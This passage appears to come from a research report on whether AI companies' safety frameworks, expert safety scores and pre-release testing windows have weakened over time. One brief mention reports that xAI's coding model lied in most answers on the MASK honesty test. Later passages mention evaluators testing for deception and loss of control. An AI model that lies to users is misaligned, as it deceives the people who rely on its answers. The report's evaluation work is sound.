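| OpenAI 2 (Apr 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| DeepMind 3.0 (Sep 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% | 53% |
| DeepMind 3.1 (Apr 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| Meta 2 (Apr 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft (Feb 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver 2.0 (Jul 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
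| xAI, second draft (Feb 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| xAI (Aug 2025) | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
| xAI (Dec 2025) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11% |
| xAI (Jun 2026) | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 55% |
| **All** | **230** | **77** | **173** | **75%** | **48%** |

The rows add up to 307 changes to existing commitments, but Zhu's text gives 306. The discrepancy comes from the row for DeepMind 3.0, which an appendix counts as 23 changes. The discrepancy does not affect the overall percentage.

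By the first share, nine of the twelve revisions mostly loosened existing commitments. The exceptions are DeepMind 3.1, Meta and the small xAI revision of December 2025. The overall result does not depend on any single company, since dropping any one of them leaves the share between 67% and 78%. Fifty-four commitments were loosened in some ways and strengthened in others. Even if all of them counted as strengthened, the share would still be about 58%.

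The 75% figure covers only commitments that changed. Of all the existing commitments that Zhu traced, roughly 43% became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, 14% became stronger and 43% stayed the same. The coding is also somewhat tilted towards finding weakening, especially in early frameworks with many firm promises. A promise that begins "we will" already has the highest score for obligation, so a later edit can lower that score but not raise it.

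The 75% figure is also not evidence that loosening is speeding up. The weakening share was 78% in revisions published before 2026 and 72% in later ones, though each period has only a handful of revisions, too few to establish a trend.

### Whether additions make up for losses

Whether the frameworks became weaker or stronger overall depends on how additions are counted. Changes to existing commitments include 230 weakenings and 77 strengthenings, a ratio of about three to one. If every addition also counts as a strengthening, the number of strengthenings rises to 250, and the frameworks as a group became slightly more demanding.

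A researcher can avoid choosing between these extremes by working out how much an addition would have to be worth for the two sides to balance. If a weakening counts as −1, a strengthening as +1 and an addition as some value *a*, the total is

77 + 173*a* − 230

The total is zero when *a* is about 0.88. This means the texts roughly held steady if a typical new commitment does nearly as much good as a typical weakening does harm, and got weaker if it does less good than that.

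Meta strongly affects this calculation because it supplied 57 of the 173 additions. Without Meta, there are 219 weakenings, 64 strengthenings and 116 additions, and each addition would have to count as 1.34 weakenings for the strengthenings and additions to offset the weakenings. Zhu also warns that the count of nine additions for Naver, a South Korean company, is too high. Naver's 2024 framework survives in English only as a summary page, so some of the commitments that look new in 2026 may have been in the original.

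Additions are generally hard to value because the codebook accepts commitments of any strength. A new sentence that says a company "may consider" outside review counts as one addition, and so does a new promise to hold back a dangerous model. But ignoring additions also creates a bias, because if a company replaces one safety procedure with another so different that no coder would match them, the old procedure counts as a loss and the new one doesn't count at all.

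### Why counts ignore importance

Anthropic replaced a firm promise to pause training with a conditional promise to delay, and Microsoft switched to reviewing its framework once a year. Both changes count as weakenings in these totals.

Meta's framework is the clearest case where counting the changes and weighing their importance give different results. It is one of the three exceptions, with 13 strengthenings and 11 weakenings. But one of those weakenings alters one of the most central rules in a safety framework. Meta went from not releasing high-risk models to releasing them with safeguards, though it also now requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. If a researcher gave the change to the release rule a weight of ten and every other change a weight of one, Meta's weakenings would total 20 against 13 for its strengthenings, and it would no longer be an exception.

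OpenAI's version 2 is the reverse case. Zhu counts 30 weakenings and two strengthenings, which makes it the most lopsided of the substantial revisions. Yet the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version "clearly better" than the old one, though still "totally inadequate", partly because it dealt much more seriously with the risk of misaligned models inside the company. Fortune (2025) reported a similar split among other specialists. Several praised the revision for its clearer risk categories, while the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

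Zhu counts relocated commitments as losses, which is usually right when they end up in a list of recommendations. But Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments to a separate document that it wrote to comply with California's law. The version there is vaguer, but breaching it could lead to a fine, whereas the original was voluntary. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how one weighs detail against legal force. Only eight commitments were relocated, too few to affect the 75%.

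Weights would deal with some of this, but someone has to choose them. The choice is most credible if the researcher makes it before seeing the results, for instance by asking a panel to rank types of commitment without seeing company names. A simpler approach is to report thresholds and consequences separately from the rest. Those two categories contain 129 of the 480 material changes, and they determine when a company must act and what it must do. Zhu has released the full coding sheet, so other researchers could test either approach without tracing the documents again.

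### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model made the first pass over all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 and correcting one. Three repeat runs by the same model identified the 249 disputed entries, which Zhu re-examined before the blind re-coding.

These checks changed some results far more than others. The share of weakenings went from 77% to 75%, and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, only because the coders took a more generous view of when a general remark in a changelog points to a particular commitment. Two more models later agreed with the final codes on that question for 94% of a sample, so the figure may now be stable, but "30% silent" is still the most fragile of the main results.

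The finding that companies disclose weakenings less often than strengthenings also calls for caution. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% compared with 30%. The gap therefore depends on the line between announced and partly announced changes, where the coders disagreed most. It also depends heavily on DeepMind, which did not fully announce any of its 23 weakenings. Without DeepMind's two revisions, the strict figures are 65% and 59%.

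Zhu considers two explanations for the gap. Changelog writers may record only the changes they had in mind, in which case they should omit strengthening and weakening changes at the same rate. Or organisations may publicise the commitments they add without mentioning those they loosen. Zhu thinks the data fit the second explanation better, but does not claim that anyone intended to hide anything. The gap depends so heavily on one company that it is too early to choose between the two explanations.

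Zhu, the only human coder, also wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. Another problem is that Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's two traced revisions contain 103 of the 230 weakenings. There is no sign that Claude coded these revisions leniently, as they have some of the highest weakening shares in the table. Still, human coding of even a hundred entries would be more useful than another run by a related model.

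Critics reading independently have confirmed some individual findings. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned readers in 2025 not to rely on OpenAI's changelog because it was incomplete. Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models concerns a footnote that Zhu later coded as a silent weakening. In that footnote, OpenAI states that variants of a model below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Because these critics were looking for problems, they can confirm that particular weakenings exist but not how common they are.

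### The Midas Project's log

The Midas Project, a non-profit, records edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits, in a public log called Watchtower. Watchtower began before Zhu's study and covers more kinds of document. In March 2025, for example, the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website safety commitments it had made under the Biden administration, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A study limited to safety frameworks would have missed this deletion.

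The case also shows that a log of edits can mislead, because a deletion from a company's website is not good evidence that the company changed its conduct. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour the commitments, and in July 2026 Anthropic had a page on its site describing how it was meeting its voluntary commitments.

Unlike Zhu, the Midas Project does not report how many commitments stayed the same or became stronger, so researchers can't use its log to calculate a rate of weakening. The group describes its work as countering "corporate propaganda" and raising awareness of corner-cutting, and a group with that purpose will naturally find more weakenings than improvements. The number of entries could also grow only because the group hired more people to look. The log is most useful for finding and dating cases, which researchers can then check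 against the documents.

Its other advantage is that it covers violations as well as edits. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases, including some in which a standard seems to have changed while the text stayed the same. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyber capability. Critics read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Adler and another critic concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. If they were right, OpenAI lowered its standard by reinterpreting a sentence, and comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change.

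### When text and practice come apart

A company can also change its practice long before it changes the text of its framework. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. AI Lab Watch pointed out the breach, and Drew reported it that autumn in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The numerical limit stayed in the framework until June 2026, when xAI replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu's data therefore show this standard weakening in June 2026, about ten months after xAI released a model that exceeded the limit.

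Counting new commitments can be just as misleading, because a company may not keep them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's legal requirements, and promised in it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law, and it published assessments of the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project points out that those assessments do not cover loss of control.

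## Expert scores of company safety and transparency

Zhu's counts give every commitment equal weight, whereas a panel of experts can judge a company as a whole and decide which changes matter. The best-known expert scores are the AI Safety Index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the non-profit SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks. Successive editions, which readers often treat as a trend, show one only if the same graders ask the same questions about the same companies each time, or if someone corrects for the differences.

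### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition of the index and covered six companies. The institute followed it with the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). For each edition, the institute's staff gather evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, then give it to a panel of outside reviewers, most of them academics.

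The reviewers grade each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very advanced AI under control), governance, and information sharing. Each domain contains several indicators, such as whether outsiders test models before release, and each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. Letter grades are converted to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores.

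| | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
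| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| **Average, all companies** | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| **Average, original six** | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The institute publishes the company scores, and the two rows of averages are calculated from them. The rows differ because of a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in which companies it includes. Suppose three firms score 60, 50 and 40, for an average of 50. The next year, two more firms join the index and score 10 each. The average falls to 34, though no firm has changed anything. The average for a fixed panel of the original three firms is still 50.

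In the AI Safety Index, the average score of the original six companies rose by 0.38 points between December 2024 and July 2026. The average for all companies was almost the same at both dates because the institute had added three low-scoring companies. More recently, between December 2025 and July 2026, the average for all companies fell by 0.28 points, but the average for the original six fell by only 0.11, and most of that drop came from xAI.

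### Weaker pledges and steady scores

In July 2026 the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, saying that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Yet the four companies' average score had risen slightly since December. Anthropic's score had fallen by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07, while Meta's had risen by 0.22.

Part of the explanation is that pause pledges belong mainly to the safety frameworks domain, which is a sixth of the overall score. If every reviewer had cut a company's frameworks grade by a full letter, such as from a B to a C, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.17.

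But the reviewers did not cut those grades by close to a full letter. In the frameworks domain, Anthropic rose from C+ to B-, Meta rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C. The companies had published fuller frameworks by then, and the reviewers praised several additions, including Anthropic's commitments to outside audits. A reviewer could reasonably think that a document had improved overall and still regret the loss of its most important promise. Counting edits also requires weighing additions against losses, but here each reviewer decides privately how to weigh them.

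The choice of indicators may also have played a part. The 2024 edition had a separate indicator for "conditional pauses". Since July 2025 the frameworks domain has had only four broad indicators (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance), so a lost pause pledge no longer has its own indicator. The pledges may not have earned much credit to begin with, since the 2024 reviewers complained that no company specified properly when it would pause.

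An overall score can also stay steady while the domain grades beneath it change. Anthropic's grade changed in all six domains between December 2025 and July 2026, rising in four and falling in two, and the changes almost cancelled out. Letter grades, by contrast, can make a tiny change look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary at 2.3.

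The overall score is therefore a poor way to detect the loss of one important commitment. The reviewers' written comments are more useful for that, although they are harder to compare across years.

### Whether the four editions form a series

The institute describes its indicators as "largely stable across iterations" and presents the index as a way to track companies over time. That is fair for the two most recent editions. The July 2026 edition keeps all 35 indicators from December 2025 and adds new ones for major safety incidents and military use. Six of the seven July reviewers had also served in December.

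The comparison is much less fair for the first two editions. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.51. Its transparency grade rose from D+ to A-, which alone added at least 0.34 to the overall score. But the institute had replaced almost all of the transparency indicators. Lobbying, for example, moved to the governance domain and then back in December 2025. In the 2024 edition, the institute had also lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage with its questionnaire. The large early rise is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic became safer.

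Reviewers' standards may change between editions even if the indicators stay the same. The institute asks for grades on an absolute scale, but it defines the scale in words. In the 2024 edition, a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort "with notable limitations", and what counts as serious may change as models become more dangerous. In the institute's December 2025 press release, Cumming (2025) noted incremental improvements in risk assessment. Seven months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had both fallen from B to C+ in that domain, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had fallen to F. The companies may have tested less thoroughly, or the reviewers may have expected more of them after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. If the reviewers did expect more, the index partly measures safety relative to capability, but nobody outside the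 panel can tell how much.

Changes in the panel add some noise to the scores. Replacing one of seven reviewers with someone who grades a full letter lower in every domain would lower every company's overall score by 0.14. That is twice the largest change among the three leading companies in the latest edition, so their scores are best treated as unchanged. Four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on all four panels. Their grades alone would track changes over time better than the published averages do, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It could publish the average for these four without revealing individual grades.

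The scores of lower-ranked companies have swung more. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points in the second half of 2025 and then fell by 0.55, although it had no published safety framework at any point. Swings like that probably come more from the grading than from changes at the company.

Replying to the questionnaire can also affect a company's score, because replies give the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack and replying is itself an indicator. Between the last two editions, Meta started replying and was the only company whose score rose, while xAI stopped replying and its score fell by 0.52 points, the largest drop after DeepSeek's. Some of each change may reflect how much the company told the reviewers.

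The institute is also an interested party. It designed the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and its president, Max Tegmark, responded to the July 2025 results by saying that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and calling for binding law. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. That is more a political position than a safety practice. An independent panel gives the grades, but the institute chooses the panel, the indicators and the evidence.

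This should make readers cautious about the level of the scores, but it matters less for the trend, because a panel that is always half a grade too harsh will still report changes correctly. A bias would distort the trend only if it grew or shrank, and the institute has incentives in both directions, since falling grades support its case for regulation and rising grades suggest that its pressure works.

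### Scores for the frameworks alone

Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, used a more detailed rubric but graded only the twelve companies' frameworks, leaving out system cards, published research and reported conduct. Their 65 criteria fall into the same four groups that the AI Safety Index uses for frameworks, and each group makes up a quarter of the total. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Each criterion has seven possible scores, from 0% if the framework does not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

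| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |
| **Median** | 18% |
| **Best existing practice on every criterion** | 54% |

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but well below it in the AI Safety Index. SaferAI's rubric gives more points for explicit promises, and DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. DeepMind's safety research and system cards, which raise its scores elsewhere, don't count in SaferAI's ratings. The Emirati company G42 came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

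The 54% also depends on which companies are included, because adding a company can raise the best score on a criterion but can never lower it. The figure could therefore rise in a later edition because of a single good clause from a newly added company.

So far, these scores cover only one point in time. SaferAI also published ratings in 2024, but those covered all of a company's public documents, so any difference from the new scores could reflect the change in scope as well as changes in the frameworks. The new scores have also gone out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which version 3.0 has since replaced.

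The project contains the beginnings of a time series, because xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. The researchers scored the new versions on the same criteria, so differences in the scores cannot come from a change in criteria. xAI's scores fell on escalation procedures, sharing information with other bodies, and outside checks of its safeguards, because its August 2025 version made several commitments optional.

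Google DeepMind lost marks for less precise danger thresholds and for a new clause that lets it consider how much risk a release adds beyond what competitors have already released. It also lost marks on governance, after replacing the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It lost further marks for vaguer language about monitoring whether safeguards still work, though it still scored 50% on that criterion afterwards.

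This re-scoring is better evidence of decline than a comparison of two index editions with different questions. But Stelling and colleagues list only the changes that lowered a score, and they don't give the size of each drop or the companies' earlier totals. In the same two revisions, Zhu found 34 commitments that were weaker or gone, 17 that were stronger and 15 that were new. Some of the stronger or new commitments may have raised scores on other criteria, so the re-scoring shows that parts of both frameworks got worse, but not whether either got worse overall.

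The totals might not have moved much in any case. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a fall from 50% to 25% on one would lower the total by only 0.4 percentage points. Anyone using this rubric to track change should publish the criterion scores for both versions alongside the totals.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The third project measures what companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's three editions. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies.

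| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators unchanged from the previous edition | – | 100 | 9 |

A high score does not mean that a company is safe. The indicators cover topics such as water use, data workers' pay and the cost of training, and a company can earn a point by disclosing a weak practice. IBM scored 95 points, but the AI Safety Index does not grade it. Transparency is still a safety standard in a sense, because outsiders need to see a company's precautions to check them.

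Judging by the averages, transparency improved sharply and then fell almost to where it began. The rise is easier to interpret than the fall because the indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024. However, the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Companies used those reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public did learn more, but much of the improvement happened because the researchers asked for reports.

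The fall of 17 points is harder to interpret, since the companies, the questions and the way of gathering evidence all changed. Four of the thirteen companies were new (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and two of them, Midjourney and xAI, had the lowest scores of all, at 14. Among the nine that returned, Wan and colleagues list six declines:

| | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 |
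| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Amazon | −2 |

The losses add up to 93 points, 66 of them from Mistral and Meta. IBM gained at least ten points, because no company had scored above 85 in 2024. The other two returning companies, AI21 Labs and Writer, are not on the list, which suggests that their scores at least held steady. If so, the average score of the nine returning companies fell by no more than about nine points, around half of the reported decline.

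Changes to the indicators may explain some of the rest. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and 36 were altered, merged or split versions of old ones. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some indicators harder to satisfy. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues also relaxed some rules. A company that lacks a piece of information can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

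A company's participation also affects its score. Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports in 2025, so the researchers found the information themselves. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and these exchanges raised the average score by nearly ten points. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost fewer points than that between editions, so their declines could reflect how much effort they put into the process. Meta and Mistral lost too many points for effort to be the only explanation.

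Direct evidence that doesn't depend on the averages also shows that some companies disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model (Stanford University, 2025). Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies described the stages and objectives of training than in earlier editions. Some decline in transparency is therefore well supported, but the 17-point figure is not a good measure of it.

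### Re-scoring old evidence under the new rubric

A fixed panel removes the effect of newcomers but not the effect of new questions. To remove that as well, the researcher has to go back to the earlier evidence and score it under the new rubric. Suppose the three firms from the earlier example average 50 in the first year, and that the index then adopts a stricter rubric and admits two firms that score 8 each:

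| | Firms | Rubric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, as published | Original three | Old | 50 |
| Year 1, re-scored | Original three | New | 42 |
| Year 2, same firms | Original three | New | 38 |
| Year 2, as published | All five | New | 26 |

The published average falls by 24 points, from 50 to 26. The stricter rubric accounts for 8 of those points and the newly added firms for 12. Only the remaining 4 reflect a change in what the original firms did. Their average on the same rubric fell from 42 to 38, about a tenth, but a news report of the published figures would say that safety had almost halved.

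The same graders should score both years, since otherwise a change of panel could account for the last 4 points. Re-scoring old reports on new questions can also make a real decline look like an improvement. Companies in 2024 did not know what the 2025 transparency index would ask, so they would have left out answers they could easily have given, and their reports would score too low. The researcher can guard against this by also scoring the new evidence under the old rubric. If the average falls under both rubrics, the decline does not depend on the choice of questions.

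All three projects could do this with material they already have. It would be easiest for SaferAI, because its criteria are fixed and most old frameworks are still available. The Future of Life Institute published the evidence behind its 2024 grades, so its current panel could grade that evidence again. The transparency researchers could start by comparing the nine unchanged indicators for the nine returning companies. This would give only 81 pairs of yes-or-no answers, but each pair would show whether a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose.

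## How long models are tested before release

Reviewers grade a company's risk assessment from documents, and their standards may shift between editions. The length of testing looks like a simpler measure, because it can be compared across companies in days and nobody has to grade it. It is also the basis of the best-known claim that AI safety standards have fallen.

### The report that testing fell from months to days

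In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that a current tester called the approach "reckless".

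The newspaper contrasted GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after six months of testing, with o3, a newer model that was about to come out. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in the work said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run the specialised misuse tests it had committed to only on older, less capable models. These tests can involve training a model further on custom data to see how dangerous it could become.

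OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework. In these accounts, OpenAI did not deny that its testing schedule had become shorter.

The testimony of eight people is good evidence that testers had less time and felt rushed. It is also direct evidence about whether competition was the motive, which statistics can rarely establish. How much testing time fell is much less certain, because "six months" seems to describe the whole testing campaign for GPT-4, while "days" describes what individual testers had for later models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles the testing periods that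 companies and evaluators have published. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but its report on the model omits how long they had access. For GPT-4o, outside testing began roughly two and a half months before OpenAI released the model in May 2024.

A testing campaign that lasts months can consist of many testers who each have a few days. Campaigns probably got shorter after GPT-4, but the published figures don't show how much time individual testers lost.

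### Following one evaluator at a time

A fairer comparison keeps the evaluator and the developer the same. METR's tests of OpenAI's models form one such series that is long enough to be useful, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides another with its tests of Anthropic's Claude models. The table also includes three evaluators with fewer published figures: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

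| Evaluator | Model | Release | Published window | Working days, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 6 days | 5 |
| METR | GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 7 days | 5 |
| METR | o3 | Apr 2025 | 15 days or three weeks | 15 |
| METR | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Three weeks | 15 |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | Two weeks | 10 |
| UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | Under a week | 5 |
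| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 8 days | 6 |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 3 working days | 3 |
| US CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | One week | 5 |
| US CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | One week | 5 |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 8 days | 6 |
| Apollo | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 3 days | 3 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The other rows come from miclchen, who used a Claude model for the research and spot-checked the results. The final column is calculated by counting "days" as calendar days unless the source says otherwise, without adjusting for public holidays.

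The time METR had to test OpenAI's models rose from about a week to about three weeks, then fell to two. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and about three weeks with o3 that spring, which it described as "only three weeks". The Financial Times story could still be true despite this rise, because METR mainly tests how well models work on their own, and people testing o3 for other dangers may have had only days. The series starts eighteen months after the release of GPT-4, so it can't show whether testing time fell earlier.

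OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for the same work. The figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. If it was counting calendar days, METR's figure is 40% higher, and a researcher who mixed companies' figures with evaluators' figures could find a trend where there was none.

UK AISI's testing time has fallen, though less steeply than the published figures suggest. Its eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 began on a Thursday and included six working days, compared with three working days for Opus 4.6. US CAISI had one week with each model. If Anthropic had decided to cut outside testing in general, both governments would probably have had less time. UK AISI may have had fewer staff free in February, or it may have needed less time because it could reuse tests from a similar model released ten weeks earlier. Three releases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

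### The 2026 releases

The METR series stops in November 2025. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described what it had access to but not for how long. OpenAI reported that Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but said only that UK AISI had a "limited amount of testing time". If METR's two weeks in 2025 and Apollo's three days in 2026 were read as one series, the drop would at least partly reflect the change of evaluator, because Apollo's testing windows were already short. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

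Testers' own accounts partly fill the gap. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The Financial Times had published a similar report fifteen months earlier, but testers were then comparing days with months. Axios doesn't say how many testers reported this or which companies they meant. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies give access voluntarily. Testers who still depend on that access have a reason to understate their complaints in public.

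The published testing windows fit these accounts. Every 2026 window in the table is between three and eight days, while METR had two or three weeks with three OpenAI models in 2025. But the table doesn't establish that testing time fell, because no evaluator in it had weeks to test a company's model in 2025 and only days to test the same company's model in 2026.

### The norm of 20 business days

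The EU Code sets a norm of at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. Twenty business days is four weeks, close to the 30 days of early access that the US government has requested.

None of the windows in the table reaches 20 working days. The longest are 75% of that norm, and the two shortest, both from 2026, are 15%. GPT-5 comes closest if one counts the time evaluators had access to the model instead of the time they spent testing it. METR received the model four weeks before its release on 7 August, which gave it exactly 20 working days of access (10 July to 6 August), but METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it had shared preliminary results by 1 August.

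A testing window below 20 days does not prove that a company broke the Code. The Code came out in July 2025, after several of these tests, and its wording covers "most" risks and methods, so it allows exceptions. A company's own staff may also have tested the model for longer than any outsider did. A shortfall does not show a decline either, because the norm is too new to have a history of compliance.

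Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer testing windows require more oversight by the company's staff and may delay releases. A model may also change so much over 20 business days that the version the evaluators tested differs from the one the public receives.

### Why counting days misleads

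Published figures measure at least three different periods. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the start of recruitment, the four weeks for GPT-5 from the start of access, and the six days for o1-preview from the start of access to the end of the work. Comparing them directly would make testing time appear to have collapsed even if nothing had changed. Testers can also have access for much longer than they spend testing. Apollo received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release, but indicated that it had tested the model for less time than that.

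Some testers can also do more with a day of access than others. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, with a cap on usage. If seven groups split a week's quota equally, each gets the equivalent of one day of full use. Some testers also get deeper access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. A week with that access may reveal more than three weeks of sending questions to an ordinary version and reading the answers.

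Evaluators often test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved while the company is still developing it. In the Financial Times report, a former OpenAI technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Early checkpoints let outside testers start sooner and influence the company's decisions, but they make the testing period look longer without giving testers more time with the model the public will use. GPT-4o's outside testers, for example, worked with checkpoints from several stages of its training.

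Even a long testing period misses important changes made after it ends, and problems can arise in the last few days before release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

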